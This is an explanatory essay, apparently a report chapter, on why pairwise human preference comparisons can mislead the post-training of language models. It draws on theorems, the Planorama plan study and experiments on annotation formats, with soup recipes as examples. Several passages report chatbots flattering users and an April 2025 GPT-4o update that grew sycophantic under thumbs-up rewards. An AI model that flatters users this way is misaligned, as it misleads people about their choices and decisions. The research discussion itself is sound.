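|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen minutes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 45 minutes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Taste until soft | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

In Zhao and colleagues' notation, α = 0.1 is how far the tasting recipe falls short for red lentils, and β = 0.9 is how useful it is for green. The tasting recipe would have served everyone, but it is nobody's favourite. The fifteen-minute recipe wins the vote with four points, and one cook in three gets hard lentils.

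A better voting rule doesn't solve the problem. If the tasting recipe were worth only 0.1 to each cook, each cook would still rank the recipes as before, so the comparisons would be identical. The tasting recipe's total would then be 0.3, and the fifteen-minute recipe would be the right choice. An algorithm given only the rankings has to treat the two cases alike, so it must do badly in at least one.

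Zhao and colleagues define a loss factor as the average usefulness of the best model that post-training could have produced, divided by that of the model it did produce. In their general theorem, they prove that for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, some set of usefulness values makes this factor grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. If a model has four times as many strategies, the lower bound on the worst-case loss factor doubles.

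The proof is easiest to follow with 100 strategies and a model that can't tell any requests apart. The requests are divided into ten equal groups. A different strategy ranks first for each group, and the other strategies rank in the same order for every group. However the algorithm uses these rankings, it must use at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies no more than a tenth of the time. That strategy could have a usefulness of nearly 1 for the group where it ranks first, while the other strategies have almost none there and every strategy has a usefulness of about 0.01 for all other requests. These values fit the rankings, so the algorithm could not have learned them from the comparisons. The trained model would then average about 0.019 per request, while always using that strategy would average about 0.109, nearly six times as much.

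### Where the theorem applies

Zhao and colleagues assume perfect comparisons to isolate the effect of the format. Of the other assumptions that limit where the theorem applies, the most important is that there are far more kinds of request than strategies or internal categories, so the model cannot respond ideally to each one. Requests for recipes meet this condition whenever they leave out the fact that decides which recipe is best, such as the kind of lentil, the size of the pan or the guest's taste. If the cooks had named their lentils and the model had used that information, it could have given each cook a perfect recipe, and comparisons would have been enough to teach it. The same would be true if the model had asked each cook "red or green?" before answering.

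The theorem also assumes that post-training creates no new strategies. Zhao and colleagues support this with findings that training on a single example can work well and that reasoning behaviours already exist in models before post-training. Heavier training may well add strategies, which the theorem as stated doesn't cover. But a model with new strategies still has to choose among them.

The problem also requires usefulness to come in fine grades. If a soup either works or doesn't, and annotators call two working soups a tie, the tasting recipe never loses. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie by default unless one output is much better, but they expect this to help only with tasks where such coarse judgements are adequate. They see more promise in adding a little cardinal feedback, such as having people flag especially poor outputs. An earlier result in voting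 theory shows that a few such judgements can keep the loss factor below a constant, however many strategies there are.

This worst-case result proves that bad sets of usefulness values exist, but not that soup recipes have them. The cases to worry about are those where a strategy is rarely the best but never terrible. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, when a model stops to check and revise its own reasoning, is one such strategy because it wastes time on easy problems but corrects mistakes on hard ones. For 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose between them as an annotator would. It preferred the direct answer for a substantial majority of the questions, whether they gave it the InstructGPT instructions or a one-line request to pick the better response.

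That fits the theory, though the judge was a language model and both answers were always correct. In real comparisons, the direct answer would sometimes be wrong and the backtracking one right. Still, if the direct approach succeeds on 80% of problems and people prefer it whenever it does, it would win 80% of comparisons against a method that gets every problem right but takes a little more reading.

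### A medical error against two small improvements

The lentil problem arises because the model can't distinguish some requests from each other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that comparisons can mislead even when the model can distinguish them. In their example, two models answer three requests. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one request, an improvement worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A's improvement is worth 250 times as much as Model B's two combined.

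No algorithm that uses only ordinal feedback, which records which response is better but not by how much, can always select the model a developer would most prefer. The proof uses two models and two requests, with each model giving the better response to one request. Two developers agree on which responses are better, but one cares more about the first request and the other about the second. They would make the same comparisons but want different models, so whichever model the algorithm selects, one developer would have preferred the other model. More data can't help, because the two developers would keep giving the same answers.

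This result is simpler than the one by Zhao and colleagues, and it doesn't establish how large the loss can be. It also applies only when there is a trade-off between requests. If training could produce a model that was best on every request, comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for trade-offs by tracking 100 held-out comparisons during a run of Direct Preference Optimization. The fit improved overall but got worse on 27% of them. Training helped some requests at the expense of others, although a better method might have improved them all.

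Every comparison between two recipes counts as one win, so a change that stops a recipe from recommending undercooked kidney beans, which are poisonous, counts the same as one that tidies the list of ingredients. The developer can handle known dangers with a pass-or-fail check, as with the walnuts. For everything else, the algorithm needs some indication of how much each difference matters, which is why Whitfill and Slocum also asked people how much they would pay for the better response.

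### Whether inconsistent choices reveal strength

A good reply to both theorems is that people's choices are not perfectly consistent. If those choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, how often people choose A over B shows how much better A is.

In the lentil example, suppose one unit of usefulness is worth 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. For the cooks with red lentils, the fifteen-minute recipe is ahead of the tasting recipe by only half a point, so they choose it 62% of the time. For the cook with green lentils, the tasting recipe is ahead by 4.5 points, so that cook chooses it 99% of the time. Over the three requests, the tasting recipe wins 58% of its comparisons with the fifteen-minute one, up from one in three with error-free choices, and it also comes first in the Borda count. The choices now reflect the size of the difference because cooks make more mistakes when two recipes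 are close in usefulness.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) explains that if one person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a learner sees many independent answers to each comparison, the learner can recover that person's scores, apart from the arbitrary zero point, and pick the best output. It can't always do so with a crowd of people who want different things.

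In a hypothetical vote, 100 people choose between a plain lentil soup and one with bacon. Twenty are vegetarians, for whom the plain soup is better by a full unit. The other 80 prefer bacon, but only by a tenth of a unit. On the same 5-point scale, nearly all the vegetarians choose the plain soup, and so do about 30 of the others by chance. The vote is 50 to 50, the same split we would expect if nobody had a preference. Yet if the plain soup were served instead of the bacon one, the vegetarians would gain 20 units in total and the others would lose only 8.

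If each person answers once, no algorithm can distinguish this crowd from an indifferent one. Gölz and colleagues calculated the resulting loss. Let β be the number of Bradley–Terry points that a full unit of usefulness is worth, so that a higher β means more consistent choices. In the worst case, with one comparison per person, the loss factor is at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This comes to 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because reliable choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. The best available method keeps the loss close to this limit however many outputs there are, which is much better than the square-root result for error-free choices. By contrast, the loss factor of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β under the usual limit on how far a model may drift from its starting point.

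Asking each person several times would reveal the vegetarians, who would choose the plain soup every time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this approach and notes that fitting a single Bradley–Terry model treats differences in taste as noise around one agreed ranking. But repeated answers have to be independent, and someone who chose the bacon soup on Monday will probably remember on Tuesday and choose it again, however slight the preference. Gölz and colleagues allow for such correlated answers and find that the limit above still applies to standard RLHF.

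The choices must also fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If soup A beats soup B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A has to beat C 88% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues show that when real choices break this pattern, training settles on the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit the observed choices, giving more weight to pairs compared more often. A developer can then change the scores by changing which soups people compare, even if nobody's tastes change.

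Zhao and colleagues anticipate this reply and doubt that inconsistency tracks strength in practice, especially for reasoning tasks. Even if it does, the learner has to know the exact relationship in advance. They prove that a small change to the formula brings the problem back. Suppose the chance of choosing A is A's usefulness divided by the combined usefulness of A and B. People then choose the better soup 53% of the time whether the two soups are worth 1 and 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.09, so their choices no longer show which request matters more. With this formula, the worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

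Whitfill and Slocum object that frequency is a poor measure of importance. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one that has it, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. If both choices get 99% of the votes, the formula gives them the same gap of 4.6 points. Whitfill and Slocum also point out that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which isn't enough to show a frequency. A reward model can still estimate one from many similar pairs, but those pairs usually come from different people, so the estimate has the same problem as the vegetarian example.

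How often readers choose one recipe over another measures, at best, how clearly they can see that it is better, not how much better it is. Readers easily notice a harmless spelling mistake in a soup recipe, but they can easily miss a cooking time that is much too short, which would ruin the soup.

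## Whether people choose the output that later serves them

A reader who picks one of two soup recipes is predicting which soup will turn out better. Most of the comparisons that developers collect are also predictions, because people make them before anyone has used either output. Researchers can test these predictions by asking people to choose first, having them use the outputs, and counting how often the chosen output worked better.

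### Choosing a plan, then following one

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this with plans for answering maths and trivia questions. A plan lists the steps to an answer without giving the answer away. If the question is where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, supplied two plans for each of 300 questions. The researchers told the models to vary the strategy, the amount of detail and the number of steps.

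On a website called Planorama, users saw a question with its two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, or declared a tie. Whatever they chose, the site then selected one of the two plans at random and showed it one step at a time. Users had a calculator for maths, a search tool for trivia, and three minutes to finish. The 126 users made 5,584 comparisons and followed plans 4,388 times, or about 19 choices for each pair of plans and seven attempts with each plan.

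Random assignment makes the results informative. In ordinary use, a cook who picks recipe A never finds out how recipe B would have turned out. And if only confident cooks pick the elaborate recipe, its good results may be due to the cooks.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. Each plan's results therefore came from a different handful of people, some of them better at arithmetic than others. To allow for this, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the skill of students at the same time. The chance that a user answers correctly is

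P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β))),

where θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when attempted with that plan, and γ is how strongly success depends on skill. The curve has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry formula, but it sets a person against a plan instead of one output against another.

Suppose γ is 1 and the two plans for a question have difficulties of 0 and 1. A strong user with a skill of 1 succeeds 50% of the time with the harder plan, while a weak user with a skill of −1 succeeds only 27% of the time with the easier one. If strong users happened to get the harder plan and weak users the easier one, a simple average would rank the plans in the wrong order. The method avoids this by using each user's results on other questions to estimate their skill.

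Speed also counts, but only for correct answers, because someone who fails slowly may have been confused or persistent. Both plans in a pair are for the same question, so the one with the lower estimated difficulty is more helpful. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they used plain averages.

### How well the choices predicted success

They then tested several ways of predicting which plan in each pair was more helpful. They took the users' majority choice, asked GPT-4o which plan would help people more, had GPT-4o follow both plans itself to see which worked better, and scored the plans with six reward models.

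| Predictor | Picked the more helpful plan, maths | Picked the more helpful plan, trivia | Picked the plan users preferred, maths | Picked the plan users preferred, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' majority choice | 52.0% | 55.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o's choice | 58.7% | 56.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o's own success with the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
| Six reward models, on average | 56.0% | 51.9% | 58.0% | 62.8% |

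No predictor reached 63%, and the users' own choices were hardly better than chance. More votes would probably not have helped, because each figure for the users already reflects the majority choice among about 19 people. A group that size would largely cancel out individuals' careless clicks, but not mistakes that most people share.

For trivia, the reward models were much better at predicting which plan people would like than which would help them. Training against such a model would mainly make plans more attractive. For maths, the difference was only two points, too small to mean much. All six reward models did worse than chance at predicting which plan would help GPT-4o, scoring between 35% and 43%, so a developer writing plans for software agents would have done better to choose the plan the models rated lower.

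Balepur and colleagues call these accuracies near random, which is slightly too harsh for the best of them. Suppose 80% of people would succeed with one plan and 70% with the other. Someone who always chose the better plan would be marked right only about 67% of the time, because with seven attempts at each, the other plan would often do as well or better. Speed adds some information, but 62.7% may not be far below the best possible score. Each subject also had only about 150 questions, so any of the users' figures could be off by eight points through chance.

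A second test compares how people did with the plan they chose and with the plan they rejected, so it doesn't require deciding which plan was better. The site ignored users' choices, so people often had to follow the plan they had just rejected. If their choices had predicted which plan would help them more, they should have done better with the plan they chose, but their accuracy and speed were mostly about the same either way. This is also evidence against the idea that each person picks what suits them, even if the crowd as a whole picks badly.

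Many pairs may have contained two plans of nearly equal merit, so that the choice made little difference. Balepur and colleagues reply that the better plan in each pair clearly outperformed the worse one. But they sorted the plans by their results before comparing them, which would produce a gap even between two identical plans. Users did notice gross errors. The site's attention checks included comparisons in which one plan was clearly wrong, and only seven users failed any check. People judging from a preview seem good at rejecting obvious failures but poor at choosing between two respectable options, which is the kind of choice that training a capable model mostly depends on.

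### What drew people to the less helpful plan

Users tended to prefer plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. For trivia, they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and for maths, they liked plans with a repetitive structure, such as "find x" followed by "find y". Balepur and colleagues used regression to predict users' preferences and the plans' helpfulness from five such surface features. The features explained about 12% of the variation in preferences for maths and 14% for trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia.

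Brevity influenced people's choices but did not determine them, and it was not always a bad guide, since shorter trivia plans did help people more. For trivia, the reward models and GPT-4o instead preferred plans with more steps. Surface features explained 37% of the models' preferences for maths and 58% for trivia, though combining seven models' judgements removes noise and makes any pattern easier to find.

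In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. One of these pairs concerned a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each game. The question was how many three-pointers she averages per game. The popular plan worked with season totals and divided by the number of games at the end. The other divided first, which gives 23 points a game. Subtracting 4 for free throws and 10 for two-pointers leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers. Everyone who followed this plan got the answer right, compared with 30% of those who followed the popular one. Balepur and colleagues suggest that people chose the method they knew.

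Other flaws appeared only in use. Users preferred a plan that used a single search to find the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. When one of them tried it, the search tool returned a page about "Super Smash". The rejected plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded. A reader could hardly have predicted this from the text of the plans.

Checking that each step is correct would not have solved the problem either. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts that used the least helpful plans, half by people and half by GPT-4o, and found that most failures happened when the person or model carried out a correct step badly. For example, "Fry the onions until golden" is correct, but a hurried cook may stop when they turn soft.

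Two studies suggest that asking people beforehand what they care about, then correcting for everything else, would not help much. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. People who valued a quality did favour models that others considered strong in it, but they did not favour responses that scored higher on measures of that quality in the text. Similarly, a cook who asks for simple recipes might choose ones that other readers call simple without favouring those with fewer ingredients.

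*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with writing, although it had almost no relation to what they chose. The effort a task required was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. The mismatch is smaller than it seems, because people ranked urgency only slightly above effort, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. But a developer who relied on their explanations would still have designed for urgency rather than effort.

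### From trivia to dinner

Planorama's questions had right answers, which made success easy to measure. Applying its results to recipes is a fairly strong inference, since a recipe is also a list of steps whose flaws may appear only when someone follows them. But cooks often have experience that Planorama's users lacked. Someone who has made lentil soup many times will see at once that fifteen minutes is too short for green lentils. Success in cooking also includes enjoying the meal, and people may predict their own enjoyment better than they predict which plan will help them answer a trivia question. Applying the results to fiction is a much weaker inference.

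The obvious way to test this for recipes is to have people rate them, cook them and rate them again. A Utah State University study surveyed people's reactions to two sets of recipe blogs, one written by students in a food literacy course and the other by an AI model imitating their style. Gilbert's account of the study for the university, *Stirring Up Trouble*, mentions no cooking or tasting by the participants.

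People rated the two sets of recipes about the same for ease of preparation, use of common ingredients and time required, and thought the AI recipes slightly more expensive. Readers can judge the ingredients and their cost from the page, but they would have to cook a recipe to know how easy and quick it is, and the survey recorded only how easy and quick the recipes looked. The similar ratings therefore show that an AI model can write a recipe that looks as practical as a student's, but not that it can write one that works as well.

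Knowing who wrote a recipe also affected people's reactions. Only about 43% said they would be just as willing to try a recipe after learning it came from AI. Many of the others objected that an AI cannot taste. Stacy Bevan, a dietetics professor who worked on the study, warns that a bad AI recipe "can look good to an inexperienced eye". When choosing a recipe for herself, Bevan relies mostly on ratings and reviews from people who have made it, which are outcome reports.

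### When the pleasant answer is the less useful one

People may misjudge an AI's advice even after using it. For *Does AI encourage lax thinking...?* (*Computers in Human Behavior*), Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people each choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's views, one challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. Jason Lee (2026) reports on the Korean site Prism Agenda that users of the affirming chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more willing to use it again. Users of the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

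These people gave their ratings after the conversation. The experiment shows that reports made after use can point in opposite directions, depending on whether the question is about enjoyment or learning, but it does not compare those reports with judgements made before use. Hall and Hart treat the longer, more detailed replies as a sign of more thought. This is plausible, but people will also write more just to defend an opinion that is under attack. The experiment covered one conversation on one kind of problem, and as Lee points out, it did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

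People's sense that they have learned something is also weak evidence that they have. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions, some with AI advice that the researchers had made sure was wrong. People with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, but were nearly twice as confident. If the researchers had asked only whether the AI had helped, they would probably have concluded that it had.

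A larger study of flattering chatbots came closer to measuring consequences. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* reports that the study's more than 2,400 participants preferred the agreeable models, trusted them more and were more willing to return to them. In two of the trials, according to PsyPost's *artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, participants read about invented social disputes in which they were supposedly in the wrong. In a third, they discussed a real dispute of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. After flattering replies, people were more convinced that they were right and, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports, less likely to apologise. That is a bad result in the invented disputes, which were designed to put participants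 in the wrong, but some participants with real disputes may have had nothing to apologise for.

Training on what people like can make this worse. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down had weakened the older signals that limited flattery. Users who clicked had read the reply, but few could have known whether its advice was good.

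### When looking is the use

The case for preview judgements is much stronger when people only want to read or look at an output, as with a short poem. A person comparing two poems has already used both, so the preview judgement and the outcome report are the same thing. The same would be true of a joke, or a picture that someone only wants to look at. Planorama's result gives no reason to distrust a choice between two outputs of this kind.

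Some advice also works this way, because when someone wants reassurance, feeling reassured is the outcome. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for people under stress, one participant got no new ideas from the conversation but valued it because it confirmed that there was nothing left to try. Another participant would have preferred to be challenged, so a developer cannot assume that everyone who talks to such a chatbot wants the same thing.

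Even for creative work, an annotator's preference may not show which output will later serve its purpose. A poem for a grandmother's birthday has to please her when someone reads it aloud, and an annotator reading it silently can only guess whether it will. A picture for a soup tin has to sell soup, and a tune that is charming once may be unbearable as an alarm. A novel is meant to be read, but an annotator who reads only the first two pages cannot know whether the ending works.

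First impressions also matter for outputs that people use later, because people rarely cook a recipe that looks unappetising. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that training only on what helps people could become paternalistic, and suggest presenting helpful outputs in a way people enjoy. A developer can apply this to soup recipes by using preview judgements to learn which ones people want to try, and outcome reports to learn which are worth cooking again.

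### A rule for relying on preview judgements

A preview judgement is enough if the person experiences what the output is meant to provide while judging it. It is also enough for identifying a particular fault if the person has had enough practice to recognise that fault when reading the output. In all other cases, the developer needs outcome reports for at least a sample of outputs. A later section explains how to collect them.

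By this rule, an ordinary reader can choose between two short poems written for that reader's pleasure. An experienced cook can reject a soup recipe that allows only fifteen minutes for cooking green lentils, and anyone can say which of two recipes looks more tempting. But if both recipes look sound to the cook and the developer wants to know which soup tastes better, someone has to make and taste both soups.

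## Choosing between pairs, ratings, rankings and questions about strength

The developer has to decide what to ask people about a soup recipe, whether they judge it on the page or after eating the soup. People could pick the better of two recipes, rate one recipe at a time, put several in order, or say how much better one is than another. The format affects how much they have to read, how much they agree with each other, and what a model can learn from their answers.

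### Choosing the better of two

In the simplest format, a reader picks one of two recipes and the developer records the choice. Choosing between short outputs, such as Christiano's robot clips, takes only seconds.

Judging recipes takes much longer. In *Large Language Models as Sous Chefs*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 rewrite recipes to make them easier to follow, then paid online workers to compare the revisions with the originals. Each worker saw one version in full and the other step by step, because the researchers worried that checking two long texts side by side would be too tiring. For each step, the worker said whether the full recipe included it and, if not, whether it made sense for the dish. The worker then chose a favourite version. The researchers had expected the task to take five minutes, but the median was 22.8. They suspect that some workers left the page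 open while doing something else, although that would distort a mean more than a median.

The layout may also have influenced the choices. In 17 of the 24 judgements, the worker preferred whichever recipe had appeared in full. The revision won 10 times out of 12 when workers saw it in full, but only 5 times out of 12 when they saw it step by step. The sample is small, but the difference is a good reason to give both outputs the same layout. Hwang and colleagues decided at random which recipe to show in full, which keeps the bias from favouring one side overall but doesn't remove it from individual answers.

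Even with a fair layout, a choice between two recipes doesn't show how much better the winner is. The theorems on ordinal data follow from this missing information.

### Adding a tie button

A reader who has no preference between two soups still has to click on one of them, and the developer can't tell that click from a real choice. A third button for ties solves this without adding any reading. The simplest way to use a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Another is an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970:

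P(A chosen) = exp(r(A)) / D

P(tie) = ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2) / D

D = exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + ν exp((r(A) + r(B)) / 2)

Here ν sets how readily people call a tie. If ν is 1 and the recipes have equal scores, the three answers are equally likely. If A is 2 points ahead, readers choose A 67% of the time, call a tie 24% of the time and choose B 9% of the time. Ties are more likely when the scores are close, so a tie pulls the two scores together.

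But people differ in how often they use the tie button. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting compare such paintings. (This is a different Zhao from the one who proved the theorem about post-training.) Some experts never called a tie, while one did so for 25.7% of the pairs. Experts who called more ties agreed less with the rest of their group, which the researchers take as a sign that too many ties hide real differences. Another possible explanation is that the experts who saw the paintings differently were less sure of themselves. A developer can partly correct for these habits by estimating a separate ν for each person.

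A tie also doesn't show whether both soups were delicious or both inedible. Two buttons, "both good" and "both bad", would record that with almost no extra effort.

### Rating one output at a time

For a rating, the reader sees one recipe and gives it a thumbs up or down, or a number from 1 to 5. This takes half as much reading as choosing between two recipes. Ratings also suit outputs that people use one at a time, since someone who has cooked only one soup this week can still rate it. Unlike a choice, ratings can show that every soup was bad.

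But people use the same scale differently. In the painting study, the experts also gave scores from 1 to 5. Zhao and colleagues showed them reference paintings for each level before they began and kept these available in a side panel. Even so, the experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. A 3 from a harsh judge can be higher praise than a 4 from a generous one. The developer can subtract each person's average from their scores, but this works only if everyone has rated outputs of roughly the same quality.

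A five-point scale is also coarse. If a reader rates 50 soups, many will get the same score, and the developer won't know which of them the reader liked best. Numerical ratings also aren't necessarily cardinal. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5. The reader might throw away a soup rated 1 but eat one rated 2, while a soup rated 5 might just have a better garnish than one rated 4.

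### Whether pairs are more reliable

Researchers who paid online crowds to label data ran into this problem before developers of language models did. They typically asked several people whether a comment was toxic and used the majority's answer. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with asking which of two comments was more toxic. Its simulated raters differed in how toxic a comment seemed to them and in how toxic it had to seem before they called it toxic. Comparing two comments doesn't involve a threshold, so it removes the second kind of disagreement.

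The Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, was used to turn the comparisons into scores. Under most conditions, the resulting labels were more accurate than those chosen by majority vote, and they were less affected when some raters answered carelessly. Majority voting also amplified prejudices that many raters shared. Comparisons reduced this problem but didn't remove it.

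Comparing every pair among 100 items takes 4,950 comparisons, and doubling the number of items roughly quadruples that. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that the number of random comparisons needed for a constant level of accuracy grew more slowly, in proportion to N log N, so going from 100 items to 200 would take about 2.3 times as many. However, this finding comes from simulated raters, which make only the mistakes that researchers build into them.

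In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people ten questions of each of three kinds. Participants rated how well a caption described its image, chose which of two captioned images had the better-matching caption, and chose the better of two captions for the same image. To compare agreement across the tasks, the researchers converted each person's ratings into choices, leaving out captions the person had rated equally.

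| Task | Average time per question | Agreement between raters (Cohen's kappa) | Average difference in quality, on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one caption | 10.2 seconds | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| Compare two captioned images | 9.5 seconds | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| Choose between two captions for one image | 9.5 seconds | 0.78 | 1.2 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The 0.85 is high largely because the two captions usually differed greatly in quality, which made the questions easy. Choosing between two captions for one image is a fairer test, because those captions differed slightly less in quality than the rated ones, and people still agreed more than when rating. Each task had only ten questions, so this suggests that comparisons are more reliable but isn't strong evidence.

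The evidence on speed is weaker. Minni and colleagues acknowledge that the times show no significant advantage, but still say their hypothesis that comparisons are faster was supported. Without one unusually slow rater, who took 18 seconds to rate each caption, the three averages are 9.0, 8.9 and 9.1 seconds. People did compare two captions in the time they needed to rate one, so they spent less time on each. Minni and colleagues also cite a study of art in which a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10. In the painting study by Zhao and colleagues, however, the experts' median times were between 12 and 46 seconds for a rating and between 21 and 28 for a comparison. For recipes, reading probably takes most of the time, so a comparison should take nearly twice as long as a rating.

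The painting study provides the best evidence on reliability, because the same experts judged the same works in both formats. There were 50 paintings in each of three categories, with five experts per category. The experts first scored every painting on five qualities, such as brushwork and composition. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category on the same qualities. Zhao and colleagues then used Kendall's W to measure how similar the five experts' rankings were. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The difference tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception, which is encouraging for using comparisons in other subjective judgments, such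 as those about stories.

But the comparisons took the experts about 108 hours, and the ratings took about seven. Each expert compared each painting about 24 times but rated it only once, and averaging over more judgements would raise agreement in any format. The researchers report that comparisons keep their advantage when the number of judgements is equal. They also converted the ratings into choices for the same 612 pairs and found that all five experts agreed on 28.7% of them, compared with 42.4% for direct comparisons. The experts had already studied every painting before they started comparing, which may have helped a little. Comparisons do seem more reliable than ratings for the same number of judgements, but it is much less clear that they are more reliable for the same amount of expert time. In 108 hours, a developer could collect ratings from about 75 experts per category instead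 of five, and their average might well be steadier than a ranking by five people.

### Pairs for AI judges

AI models also judge outputs more accurately by comparing two than by scoring each one, at least when the outputs are computer programs. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write 20 programs for each of a set of contest problems and then choose the best one. In a test on 500 pairs of programs, it was right 86% of the time when it compared the two directly and 59% when it judged them separately. When judging separately, it approved most of the correct programs but also many of the wrong ones.

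Comparisons also achieved a similar result with much less judging. On the 64 hardest problems, 280 separate judgements led the model to a correct program 26% of the time, while 40 comparisons did so 23% of the time. The complete system reached 50% by using the criticisms from each comparison to rewrite the programs, then comparing them again.

The complete system did less well outside programming. Zhou and colleagues tried it on 82 questions from a range of subjects. Accuracy rose in mathematics, physics and biology but fell from 75% to 50% in the humanities and social sciences. They suggest that repeated selection amplifies the judge's mistakes where it can't tell good answers from bad ones. That is plausible, but only eight questions were in the humanities and social sciences, so the drop amounts to about two answers. They also didn't test separate scores, so we don't know whether those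 would have worked better. The 86% is a good reason to use comparisons when an AI judge has to find the recipe with the impossible cooking time, but it is little evidence of whether the judge can choose between cumin and bacon.

### Rankings, best of several and groups

A reader can also see several recipes at once. In a full ranking, the reader orders them all, as Ouyang's contractors did with four to nine outputs. In a best-of-several question, the reader picks only the best, as Ziegler's did with four. Both formats require reading every output. Four recipes of 300 words each take about five minutes to read, and by the fourth the reader may have forgotten how much lemon was in the first. Picking the best is easier than ranking them all, but the developer doesn't learn which recipe was worst. That may matter more than knowing the best if the aim is to stop a model from writing terrible recipes.

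*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a way to judge many outputs at once if people can take them in at a glance. A program groups similar clips of a simulated robot and shows the groups in a circular chart. The user picks two groups, watches their clips, and can move a clip from one group to the other or remove it. The user then says which group is closer to the desired behaviour. If the groups contain eight clips and five, the program records eight pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers also tried recording every possible pair (40 in this example), but the robots then often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

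Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning taught a one-legged robot to move to the right, using this interface and an ordinary one for pairs for 21 minutes each. They gave nearly twice as many preferences with groups as with pairs. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% of those from pairs. The robots trained on groups earned an average reward of 1,043, against 648 for pairs, and did better in seven of the ten cases. With only ten people, the difference in reward was not statistically significant.

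The experts complained about both designs. Seven disliked how little the pair interface showed them, and one called it "slightly boring and repetitive". They rated the group interface more efficient and more useful, but harder to use. One said it needed several rounds of practice. The participant whose robot achieved the best result in the study found it "more cognitively demanding".

In simulations, users who chose their own groups produced robots with 69% higher rewards than users who judged pairs. When every method was limited to the same number of preferences, groups that the program suggested did worse than pairs, and groups that users chose did somewhat better, but not significantly. So the format helps mainly because it yields more preferences per minute, and perhaps because people choose more varied comparisons than the program does. It could suit pictures but not soup recipes, because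 people can't take in eight recipes at a glance.

### Asking how much better one output is

Economists often measure how strongly people want something by asking what they would pay for it. Whitfill and Slocum used this method to build CardinalPrefs, a public dataset of more than 25,000 judgements by five labellers. Each labeller saw a request with two responses, moved the better one to the top and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the other, though they never actually paid. For some of the data, the labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1, rather than in dollars.

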